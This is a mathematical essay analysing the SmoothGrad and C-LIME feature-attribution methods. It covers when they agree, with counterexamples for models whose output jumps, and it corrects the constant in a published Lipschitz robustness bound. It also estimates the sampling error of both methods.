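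The covariance formula also implies linearity, meaning that the explanation of $\alpha f + \beta g$ is $\alpha$ times the explanation of $f$ plus $\beta$ times that of $g$. If a bank averages the scores of two models, it can average their explanations instead of computing new ones. The formula implies proportionality as well. For a linear model $f(x) = \theta\cdot x + b$, Agarwal and colleagues show that the explanation is $k(x)\,\theta$ for some number $k(x)$, which is 1 here because the gradient is $\theta$ everywhere. Their proof also covers models that apply one smooth function to $\theta\cdot x + b$, such as logistic regression, where $k(x)$ is the average slope of that function. Proportionality also means that neither method gives short explanations in general, since a linear model that uses 200 features gets non-zero scores for all 200.

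### Models whose output jumps

Let $f(x) = 1$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and a noisy copy lands exactly on the jump with probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0 for every input and every noise scale. For C-LIME the covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-x)f(a)\bigr] = \int_0^\infty (a-x)\,p(a)\,da = \sigma^2 p(0) = \sigma\,\varphi(x/\sigma),$$

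where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives a score of $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$.

| Input x | Noise scale σ | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.242 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.989 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

You can check the first row by drawing many standard normal numbers, labeling the positive ones 1 and the others 0, and fitting a line. Its slope will be close to 0.4. Reducing the noise does not close the gap at the jump, where the C-LIME score grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

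The proof fails at the integration by parts, which assumes that $f$ is the integral of its derivative. Functions with this property are called absolutely continuous. The step function is not absolutely continuous, because its derivative integrates to zero while its value rises by 1. Agarwal and colleagues use a version of Stein's lemma that requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite average size. The step function meets both requirements, so the lemma as they state it is false.

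The missing condition appears in the statistics literature. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) states Stein's 1981 lemma for functions that are continuous and "almost differentiable", which means absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to a coordinate axis. The gradient must also have a finite expected length. *Excess Optimism* (2016) also notes that Stein's formula does not directly apply without continuity and weak differentiability. Continuity alone is not enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. SmoothGrad would again return 0 for this function, and C-LIME would not.

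*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* also extends the lemma to functions with a finite number of jumps. Applied to the two explanation methods in one dimension, with jumps at $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$, the extension becomes

$$\text{C-LIME}(x) = \text{SmoothGrad}(x) + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\varphi\Bigl(\frac{\delta_k - x}{\sigma}\Bigr)\,\bigl[f(\delta_k^+) - f(\delta_k^-)\bigr],$$

where the bracket is the height of the jump. For the step function the sum is $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$, exactly the gap in the table. A decision tree has a constant output between its thresholds, so its SmoothGrad explanation is zero and its C-LIME explanation consists entirely of jump terms. Suppose a tree scores applicants 0.2 below an income of 40,000 dollars, 0.5 from there to 70,000 and 0.8 above. At 60,000 dollars, with a noise scale of 10,000, the C-LIME score for income is $0.3 \times 0.054 +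 0.3 \times 0.242 \approx 0.089$. Random forests and boosted trees behave the same way, because they add up the outputs of many trees.

A model with a continuous score can also have a discontinuous decision. The bank's loan score is continuous, but its decision to approve at 0.5 or more is a step function. Suppose an applicant has an income of 60,000 dollars, a debt of 10,000 and ten years in the job, so that noise with $\sigma = 1$ practically never takes the tenure below three years. For the decision, coded as 1 or 0, SmoothGrad returns $(0,0,0)$ and C-LIME returns about $(0.12, -0.24, 0)$. C-LIME is clearly more informative here, because SmoothGrad returns the same zeros for every applicant. Those zeros are perfectly robust but give no information about the decision.

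Averaging $f$ over the noise gives a function of $x$, $\mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, that is smooth even if $f$ is not. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) proves that the gradient of this function is $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}[f(a)(a-x)]$ whenever $f(a)^2$ has a finite mean. C-LIME is therefore the gradient of the average output, whereas SmoothGrad is the average of the gradients. The two are equal when averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, but they differ when $f$ has a jump.

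Researchers who train control policies for simulated robots face the same choice, since they can estimate a gradient by averaging the simulator's gradients or from its outputs alone. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) proves that the output-based estimate stays correct on average when the function has jumps. The gradient-based estimate needs continuity, and the paper uses the step function as its counterexample. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) repeats the warning that averaged gradients can be biased for discontinuous functions. On the step function, the averaged gradients also have a measured variance of zero, so rerunning SmoothGrad to check whether it has converged gives the same wrong answer every time.

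The first proposition in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) contains a related error. The paper treats explanation methods as ways of approximating the model near an input. C-LIME minimises the squared error between the outputs of the model and a linear fit, and SmoothGrad minimises $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(a) - w\|^2$, the squared distance between the model's gradient and the fit's weights. According to the proposition, the SmoothGrad loss is zero only if the model and the linear fit differ by a constant. The step function is also a counterexample here, because $w = 0$ matches its gradient almost everywhere but the function is not constant.

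Theorem 1 holds for ReLU networks, since they have kinks but no jumps. A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant, and *Second order Stein* (2018) proves a version of Stein's formula for Lipschitz functions. The proof uses the fact that their weak gradient, which is the gradient used in the formula, equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. For the monitoring system that outputs the higher of two temperatures, both methods with $\sigma = 0.1$ give $(0.514, 0.486)$ at the readings $(1.005, 1.000)$ and $(0.486, 0.514)$ at $(0.995, 1.000)$. The raw gradient changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ between the same readings.

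A very steep continuous model satisfies the theorem but can still behave in practice as if it had a jump. If we replace the step with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, centred on the input, the expected SmoothGrad score with $\sigma = 1$ is 0.399, as the theorem requires. But each noisy copy has only a 0.0004 chance of landing on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. With 100 copies, about 96 per cent of SmoothGrad runs return 0 and most of the rest return 10. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* calls this "empirical bias", because almost every sample looks wrong even though the estimate is right on average.

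Theorem 1 is correct with this condition, which is easy to add. Without it, the Lipschitz theorem for C-LIME would also be wrong. The step function's gradient is bounded by zero almost everywhere, so the theorem would wrongly imply that its C-LIME explanation never changes.

### How far C-LIME is from LIME

Agarwal and colleagues write "LIME" in the formula of Theorem 1, but the proof is for C-LIME, which fits only linear models and drops LIME's distance weights, regulariser, bins and on-off switches. They argue that the distance weights are unnecessary because copies of the input made with Gaussian noise already tend to lie close to it.

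Dropping the weights costs little. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that fitting with weights gives the same expected result as fitting without them on samples from a different distribution, whose density is proportional to the old density times the weight. If the samples are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and the weight is $e^{-\|a-x\|^2/\nu^2}$, the new distribution is also Gaussian, with

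$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{2}{\nu^2}.$$

For $s = 1$ and $\nu^2 = 2$, this gives $\sigma = 0.707$. Weighted C-LIME is thus ordinary C-LIME with less noise, and it equals SmoothGrad at that smaller noise scale.

The regulariser does break the equality. Agarwal and colleagues also derive a ridge version of C-LIME, which adds the penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error. Its solution is

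$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a)).$$

SmoothGrad has no ridge term, so for $\lambda > 0$ the two explanations differ unless both are zero. If $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, ridge C-LIME is SmoothGrad multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, which leaves the order of the features unchanged but can shrink their scores a great deal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 0.91 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

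If the noise scale differs between features, the order can change too. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for income and 0.1 for debt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loan scores of 0.1 and −0.2 become 0.091 and −0.018, so income looks five times as important as debt instead of half as important.

A penalty that looks negligible can also dominate when it is combined with distance weights. Tan and colleagues give the example of LIME on an image with 20 patches and the default weighting width of 0.25. A sample with half of its patches switched off gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and one with a single patch off gets about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 in 100,000 samples have at most one patch off. The weighted squared error is therefore tiny compared with the penalty, and LIME tends to return scores near zero. In the original implementation, the penalty shrinks relative to the average squared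 error in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so its effect eventually fades. But 16,384 samples were not enough for one of their test images, where two random seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) below 0.4.

Whether LIME varies features continuously or switches them on and off makes the largest difference. For a linear model, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights $\theta_i$, while LIME with on-off switches recovers the products $\theta_i x_i$. The loan applicant's income therefore scores 0.1 under SmoothGrad and C-LIME but 0.6 under LIME, and drawing more samples does not remove this difference.

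The same paper tested this on real data from the World Health Organization. It trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then explained 100 test predictions. SmoothGrad's explanations were close to the raw gradients. LIME's explanations fell in a separate group with those of Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values by regression) and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time).

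### The equivalence experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on three classification datasets after removing all categorical features.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 10,503 | 15 | 96.3% |
| Online shopping sessions | 12,330 | 11 | 99.8% |

For each dataset, they trained a two-layer neural network with 10 nodes per hidden layer on 80 per cent of the examples. The networks used ELU units, which resemble ReLU units but curve smoothly towards a constant for negative inputs. They then computed SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, for every example in the remaining 20 per cent. They measured the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the scores) between the two explanations of each example and averaged it over the examples.

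The average distance between the two methods' explanations fell as the number of noisy copies grew. On all three datasets, the explanations were close once there were about 100 copies, far fewer than the paper's sample-size bounds require. On the bankruptcy data, they converged faster with less noise, at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and 0.01, and more slowly for a network whose training stopped early, at 86 per cent accuracy.

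The experiment is useful evidence of how quickly the two explanations converge, but it could not have shown the problem with jumps. ELU networks are continuous, so Stein's lemma applies to them and the distance had to approach zero as the number of copies grew. A test on a decision tree would have shown a gap that remains however many copies are used. The L1 distance is also absolute, so it is small whenever both explanations are small, as they are when a classifier's output is nearly flat around an input.

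The reported accuracy of 99.5 per cent does not fit the description of the simulated data. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with unit variance in both directions, centred on $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$. The clouds overlap, so even the best possible classifier is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The reported accuracy means 199 correct answers out of 200 test examples, which such a classifier would achieve about once in 700,000 attempts. Either the data or the accuracy must differ from what the paper reports. This does not affect the equivalence result, because Theorem 1 holds for an ELU network whether or not its predictions are accurate.

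## The Lipschitz bound for smoothed explanations

For a continuous model, SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected explanation, so one robustness proof covers both methods. Agarwal and colleagues give such a proof in their Theorem 2. Suppose the model's gradient is never longer than $\nabla f_{\max}$, and the noise is independent across features with scale $\sigma$. If $\phi$ is the expected explanation from either method, the theorem states that

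$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2 \le \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}\,\|x-y\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The guarantee weakens as the gradient bound grows or the noise scale shrinks. The number of features does not appear in the Lipschitz bound. Neither does curvature, so the theorem covers ReLU networks, whose raw gradients have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The theorem has the right form, but its constant is too small because the proof loses a factor of two. The correct constant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$, or about $0.798\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$, 60 per cent larger than the stated one.

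### The proof

At the inputs $x$ and $y$, SmoothGrad averages the same function, $\nabla f$, over two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the densities of the two clouds, then

$$\phi(x)-\phi(y) = \int \nabla f(a)\,\bigl(p_x(a)-p_y(a)\bigr)\,da.$$

Where the clouds overlap, the densities largely cancel, so the gradients there contribute little to the difference. Since no gradient is longer than $\nabla f_{\max}$,

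$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2 \le \nabla f_{\max}\int |p_x(a)-p_y(a)|\,da.$$

It remains to show that the clouds around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely. Agarwal and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(p_x/p_y)$ over points drawn from $p_x$. For these Gaussians the logarithm equals $(\|a-y\|^2-\|a-x\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. In $d$ dimensions the first squared distance averages $d\sigma^2+\|x-y\|^2$ and the second averages $d\sigma^2$, so

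$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|x-y\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The terms containing $d$ cancel, which is why the constant does not depend on the number of features.

Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} = \frac{\|x-y\|_2}{2\sigma}.$$

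The integral of $|p_x-p_y|$ is twice the total variation distance, but Lemma 5 in the paper's appendix equates the two. For two clouds that do not overlap, the integral is 2, while the total variation distance is a difference between two probabilities and so cannot exceed 1. Multiplying by $\nabla f_{\max}$ would give the theorem if the two quantities were equal. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the same argument proves a constant of $\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$.

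### A check on the absolute value function

The error matters only if some model actually breaks the stated bound, and $f(x)=|x|$ does. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so $\nabla f_{\max}=1$. SmoothGrad returns the probability that a noisy copy is positive minus the probability that it is negative:

$$\phi(x) = 2\,\Phi(x/\sigma)-1.$$

The slope of this curve at zero is $2\varphi(0)/\sigma = 0.798/\sigma$, but the theorem allows at most $0.5/\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, the explanation rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.080 at $x=0.1$, while the stated bound permits a change of at most 0.050.

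The stated bound also fails at $\sigma=0.1$ for an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs, the monitoring system that outputs the higher of two temperature readings. Suppose the readings change from $(1.0025,\,0.9975)$ to $(0.9975,\,1.0025)$, a step of length 0.0071. SmoothGrad then changes from $(0.514,\,0.486)$ to $(0.486,\,0.514)$, a change of 0.040, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.035.

### The sharp constant

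The derivation below is a calculation, not a published correction. The proceedings page for the paper by Agarwal and colleagues lists none.

Pinsker's inequality is not exact for Gaussians, and it isn't needed here. Only the direction from $x$ to $y$ matters, because the two clouds are identical in every direction perpendicular to it. Along that line the densities are two bell curves that cross halfway between the inputs. If $r$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$, their total variation distance is exactly $2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$, and therefore

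$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2 \le 2\,\nabla f_{\max}\,\bigl(2\,\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1\bigr).$$

The right-hand side rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it always lies below its tangent at $r=0$. The slope of that tangent is the Lipschitz constant:

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

The model $|x|$ attains this constant, so no smaller constant works for all models. It also attains the curved bound at every distance $r$, for the inputs $-r/2$ and $r/2$. The table gives the limits as multiples of $\nabla f_{\max}$.

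| Distance between inputs | Limit as stated | Limit with the sharp constant | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5σ | 0.250 | 0.399 | 0.395 |
| 1σ | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.766 |
| 2σ | 1.000 | 1.596 | 1.365 |
| 2.5σ | 1.250 | 1.995 | 1.577 |
| 4σ | 2.000 | 3.192 | 1.909 |

In the worst case, the stated limit is too low at every distance below about 3.8σ. It holds at larger distances, but it stops being informative at 4σ, where it reaches $2\nabla f_{\max}$, because two vectors of length at most $\nabla f_{\max}$ can never differ by more than that.

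The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is well known in randomized smoothing, a technique that makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over Gaussian noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over noise with $\sigma=1$ makes it $\sqrt{2/\pi}$-Lipschitz. The proof moves the derivative from the function to the Gaussian density, then bounds the gradient by the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. *GREAT Score* (2023) restates the lemma for general $\sigma$, where the constant is $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$.

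For outputs between 0 and 1, this constant is twice as large as necessary. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives a constant of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.399$ for the worst such function. The 2019 proof assumes only that the function's size is at most 1, so it also covers functions that range from −1 to 1. Its constant is exact for those functions. Gradients can reverse direction, so they require the larger constant.

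A version of the theorem appeared before SmoothGrad in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011), which uses Gaussian noise to make convex functions easier to minimise. Its Lemma 9 states that if a function is $L_0$-Lipschitz, the gradient of its smoothed version is $L_0/\sigma$-Lipschitz in any dimension, and that no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a continuous model, SmoothGrad is the gradient of the smoothed version. More than one proof therefore supports the bound's dependence on $\sigma$ and its independence from dimension, and only the factor 0.5 must be dropped.

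### When the gradient barely varies

The sharp constant can still be far too pessimistic for a particular model. A linear model has a long gradient if its weights are large, but its explanation never changes. The proof suggests a simple improvement. Subtracting a fixed vector $c$ from every gradient shifts both explanations by $c$ and leaves their difference alone. We can therefore replace $\nabla f_{\max}$ by $R$, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of the model's gradients:

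$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{R}{\sigma}.$$

For a linear model $R=0$, and the bound correctly says that nothing changes.

The loan model has two gradients, $(0.1,-0.2,0.1)$ below three years in the job and $(0.1,-0.2,0)$ above. The longer gradient has length 0.245, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.195 at $\sigma=1$. Both gradients lie within 0.05 of $(0.1,-0.2,0.05)$, so using $R=0.05$ lowers the constant to 0.040. This constant is exact, because the SmoothGrad score for tenure is $0.1\,\Phi((3-x_3)/\sigma)$, whose steepest slope is 0.040. Between 3.01 and 2.99 years, where the raw gradient jumps, SmoothGrad changes by 0.0008.

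The constant in Theorem 2 is valid as stated when the radius $R$ is at most about 63 per cent of $\nabla f_{\max}$. A one-feature model that never decreases meets this condition because its slopes lie between 0 and $\nabla f_{\max}$, so $R$ is at most half of $\nabla f_{\max}$.

### Models without a usable gradient

Theorem 2 does not cover C-LIME on a decision tree, because C-LIME and SmoothGrad differ when the output jumps. We can still derive a bound from the size of the output alone.

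Suppose $|f(a)|\le M$ for every input. Expected C-LIME is the gradient of the average output $F(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma z)]$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. How fast the explanation changes therefore depends on the second derivatives of $F$. Moving both derivatives onto the Gaussian density gives the Hessian

$$\nabla^2 F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\sigma z)\,(zz^\top - I)\bigr].$$

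In the direction of any unit vector $u$, the curvature is the average of $f\cdot((u\cdot z)^2-1)$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Here $u\cdot z$ is a single standard normal number $s$, whatever the dimension, so the curvature is at most

$$\frac{M}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|s^2-1| = \frac{4\varphi(1)\,M}{\sigma^2} \approx 0.97\,\frac{M}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is a Lipschitz constant for expected C-LIME, and the model need not be differentiable or even continuous. The worst case is a model that outputs $-M$ within distance $\sigma$ of some plane and $M$ elsewhere.

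*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gave a looser form of this bound a year before Theorem 2. It shows that if the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2F/\sigma^2$. The proof bounds the Hessian's $zz^\top$ and $I$ terms separately, by $F/\sigma^2$ each, and adds the bounds. Because the two terms partly cancel, bounding them together halves the constant. The proof also uses Stein's formula for locally Lipschitz models, so it does not cover SmoothGrad on trees.

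In research on certified classifiers, *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) has the same $2M/\sigma^2$ bound for a smoothed loss function. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) bounds the curvature after smoothing between $-1/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change C-LIME's attributions, so we can shift outputs from $[0, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. With $M=0.5$, the constant is $0.484/\sigma^2$.

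For the step function, expected C-LIME is $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$, whose steepest slope is $0.242/\sigma^2$, half the bound. The decision tree in the earlier example has scores from 0.2 to 0.8, so $M=0.3$. With a noise scale of 10,000 dollars, the bound limits the change in the C-LIME score to 0.029 when an applicant's income moves by 1,000 dollars. The score actually rises from 0.089 to 0.093 between 60,000 and 61,000 dollars.

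However, this constant depends more strongly on the noise. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples it but only doubles the constant in Theorem 2. At a noise scale of 1,000 dollars, the tree's constant is 100 times larger.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The sharp linear bound stops being informative at a distance of $2\sigma/0.798$, or about 2.5σ, where it allows a change of $2\nabla f_{\max}$. The bound based on outputs stops being informative at a shorter distance, about 1.65σ. A C-LIME explanation of an output bounded by $M$ has length at most $0.798\,M/\sigma$, and at that distance the bound allows even the longest such explanation to reverse completely.

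Even these distances are optimistic, because most explanations are shorter than the longest gradient. Averaging gradients that point in different directions gives a short vector, and the theorem limits the absolute change in that vector, not the change relative to its length. If an explanation is 0.3 times as long as $\nabla f_{\max}$, it could shrink to zero within 0.38σ without violating the bound. The explanation of $|x|$ shrinks almost this fast, from 0.3 at $x=0.385\sigma$ to 0 at $x=0$.

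The guarantee is somewhat informative for tables with a moderate number of features. The bankruptcy data, for example, has 15 features scaled to unit variance. With $\sigma=1$, changing every feature by 0.1 moves the input by 0.39 and changes the explanation by at most 0.31 times the gradient bound.

The bound guarantees almost nothing on images. With a noise scale of 15 per cent of the pixel range, the midpoint of the scales Smilkov and colleagues preferred, 2.5σ is 0.376 of the pixel range. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, this allows each value to change by about a quarter of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for an image file with whole-number values to record. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks change each value by up to 8 steps, and a change of 8 steps in every value moves the input by 81σ.

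The fact that the constant in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on dimension is therefore less valuable than it seems. It holds when we measure the step by its Euclidean length and fix the noise per feature. But noise with scale $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features moves an input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in total. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* also gives a bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $u$, with constant $L_0\sqrt d/u$. Gaussian noise of the same typical length has $\sigma = u/\sqrt d$, so its constant, $L_0/\sigma$, is also $L_0\sqrt d/u$. In both cases robustness depends on how far the noise moves the input.

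SmoothGrad can make explanations of images more robust even when the bound is vacuous. Wang and colleagues attacked the explanations of 1,000 ImageNet images, with per-pixel limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their SmoothGrad used 50 samples and a noise scale σ of 20 per cent of each image's range. They multiplied both the SmoothGrad explanation and the raw gradient by the input. Even at the smallest limit, an attack that changes every pixel by the full 2 moves the input by at least 15σ. They measured the change in explanations with the cosine distance, which is 0 when two explanations point in the same direction, and combined the four attack sizes into one score. The raw gradient scored 0.93 under each of two attacks, while SmoothGrad scored 0.49 and 0.47. Theorem 2 cannot explain this improvement at these distances, so it must come from properties of the network that a bound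 on the gradient's length does not capture.

The same paper's theoretical comparison of SmoothGrad with the raw gradient is weaker than it looks. It claims that the raw gradient of an $L$-Lipschitz model is robust with a constant proportional to $L$, and derives a noise level above which SmoothGrad's bound is smaller. But the constant in the proof is $2L$ divided by the distance between the input and its worst neighbour. At a kink of a ReLU network, that distance can be arbitrarily small, so there is no finite constant to compare with SmoothGrad's bound.

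### Finding the gradient bound

Evaluating the bound in Theorem 2 requires knowing $\nabla f_{\max}$. Computing gradients at many inputs gives only a lower bound on this value, since the steepest region may lie between those inputs. A ReLU network has one gradient for each pattern of active and inactive units. Searching all the patterns quickly becomes impossible as the network grows, since 20 units have about a million patterns and 100 units have about $10^{30}$.

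The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, because each matrix lengthens a vector by at most a factor of its norm and a ReLU never lengthens it. This bound takes little compute but can be far too large. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, where both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, although the true gradient has length 1. Composing 16 copies of this network still gives $|x|$, with a gradient of length 1, but the product of the norms is now $2^{16}=65{,}536$. At $\sigma=1$, the resulting guarantee is uninformative for steps longer than about 0.00004.

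One solution is to build a gradient bound into the model. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks whose architecture enforces a Lipschitz constant, so the bound is known before training. It also points out that smoothing an arbitrary classifier gives a similar bound, with a constant that depends only on the noise. Neither option helps someone who has to explain an existing network without modifying it.

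Even an exact value of $\nabla f_{\max}$ can give a loose bound, because it depends only on the steepest point of $f$. Adding $0.01\sin(100x_1)$ to the loan score raises the largest gradient norm from 0.245 to 1.12, and the constant at $\sigma=1$ from 0.195 to 0.896. The expected explanation barely changes, because the noise averages the ripple to almost zero.

The output-based bound can fix this. Explanations are additive, so we can apply Theorem 2 to the original loan score and the output-based bound to the ripple, where $M=0.01$. The total constant is $0.195+0.010=0.205$. This works for any model that splits into a part with a modest gradient and a small but jagged remainder.

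For a class probability, the output bound makes $\nabla f_{\max}$ unnecessary. The constant $0.484/\sigma^2$ holds for every classifier and is smaller than $0.798\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$ whenever $\sigma$ exceeds $0.61/\nabla f_{\max}$. For a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the two constants at $\sigma=1$ are 0.484 and 798. Users who explain the scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities can't use this bound, because those scores usually have no fixed limit.

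### Changes in the ranking

Many users read only the order of the features. The bound protects the order of two features only if their scores are far enough apart. A change of length $\delta$ in the whole explanation can change the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\delta$. The order therefore survives any step of length $r$ if the gap between the scores is larger than

$$\sqrt2\cdot 0.798\,\frac{\nabla f_{\max}\,r}{\sigma} \approx 1.13\,\frac{\nabla f_{\max}\,r}{\sigma}.$$

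In the monitoring system with $\sigma=0.1$, a gap of 0.113 between the two attributions guarantees that a step of 0.01 won't reverse their order. At the readings $(1.005,\,1.000)$ the gap is 0.028, and lowering the first reading by 0.01 reverses the order. The explanation changes by 0.040, which is within the sharp limit of 0.080.

With many features, a much smaller relative change can replace the whole list of top features. Suppose an image explanation has length 1, and each of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels scores 0.0005 higher than a different one of the next 1,000. Changing both scores in a pair by 0.00025 can close the gap, and closing all 1,000 gaps this way takes a change of length $0.00025\times\sqrt{2000}\approx 0.011$. Changing the explanation by slightly more than 1 per cent of its length could therefore replace every pixel in the top 1,000, and a Lipschitz bound that guaranteed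 98 per cent stability by length would not rule this out.

In practice, smoothing can also reduce the distance between the original and attacked explanations while preserving the order of their features less well. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, SmoothGrad explanations kept their direction better than raw gradients under attack, with cosine-distance scores of 0.62 against 0.70. But their rank correlation with the original explanation was lower, at 1.67 against 1.85 on a scale where 3 means identical rankings at all four attack sizes. A second attack showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad did better on both measures.

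## Finite samples and the variance of the gradient

The Lipschitz bound applies to the expected explanation, which averages over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. In practice, a user averages over perhaps 50 copies. The resulting explanation tends to lie further from the expected one when the model's gradient varies more from copy to copy.

This gradient variance is easy to confuse with the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The user chooses the noise variance, while the gradient variance is a property of the model around one input. If $a$ is a noisy copy of $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is the expected SmoothGrad explanation, the gradient variance is

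$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(a) - \phi(x)\|_2^2.$$

This is the trace of the gradient's covariance matrix, in other words the sum of the variances of the $d$ partial derivatives.

### How large the sampling error is

Suppose SmoothGrad uses $n$ independent copies $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and let $e_i = \nabla f(a_i) - \phi(x)$ be the deviation of each gradient from the mean. The sampling error is the average of these deviations, so

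$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi_n(x) - \phi(x)\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[e_i\cdot e_j] = \frac{V(x)}{n}.$$

The terms with $i \ne j$ vanish because the deviations are independent and average to zero.

For the loan applicant with four years in the job and $\sigma=1$, the tenure derivative is 0.1 with probability 0.159 and 0 otherwise. The gradient variance is $0.1^2 \times 0.159 \times 0.841 = 0.00133$. With 50 copies, the root mean square error is 0.005, about a third of the expected score of 0.016. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 1,300 copies.

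For smooth models, less noise means less gradient variance. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality states that the variance of a smooth function $g(a)$ is at most $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(a)\|_2^2$. Applying it to each partial derivative of $f$ and adding up gives

$$V(x) \le \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|H(a)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. For $f(x)=x^2$ the two sides are equal, at $4\sigma^2$.

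This pattern does not hold at kinks. At the kink of $|x|$, half the copies have a derivative of 1 and half have −1, so $V=1$ and the mean squared error is $1/n$ for every $\sigma$. At $x=0.1$, the gradient variance is 0.99 with $\sigma=1$, 0.53 with $\sigma=0.1$ and almost zero with $\sigma=0.01$. Reducing the noise therefore helps a ReLU network only at inputs that are far from a kink compared with $\sigma$.

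Less noise can increase the gradient variance. For the ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, centred on the input, $V$ is about 399 at $\sigma=1$ and 3,970 at $\sigma=0.1$, because more copies land on the steep part. The expected score also rises tenfold, so the error falls relative to the score.

C-LIME has no gradients to average. Its error depends on the misfit $r(a)$, the difference between the model's output and the best linear fit. The standard large-sample formula for least squares gives

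$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w_n - w\|_2^2 \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(a)^2\,\|a-x\|_2^2\bigr]}{n\,\sigma^4}.$$

The table compares the two methods on one-feature models. Dividing an entry by $n$ gives the mean squared error.

| Model | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2$, any input | 4σ² | 10σ² |
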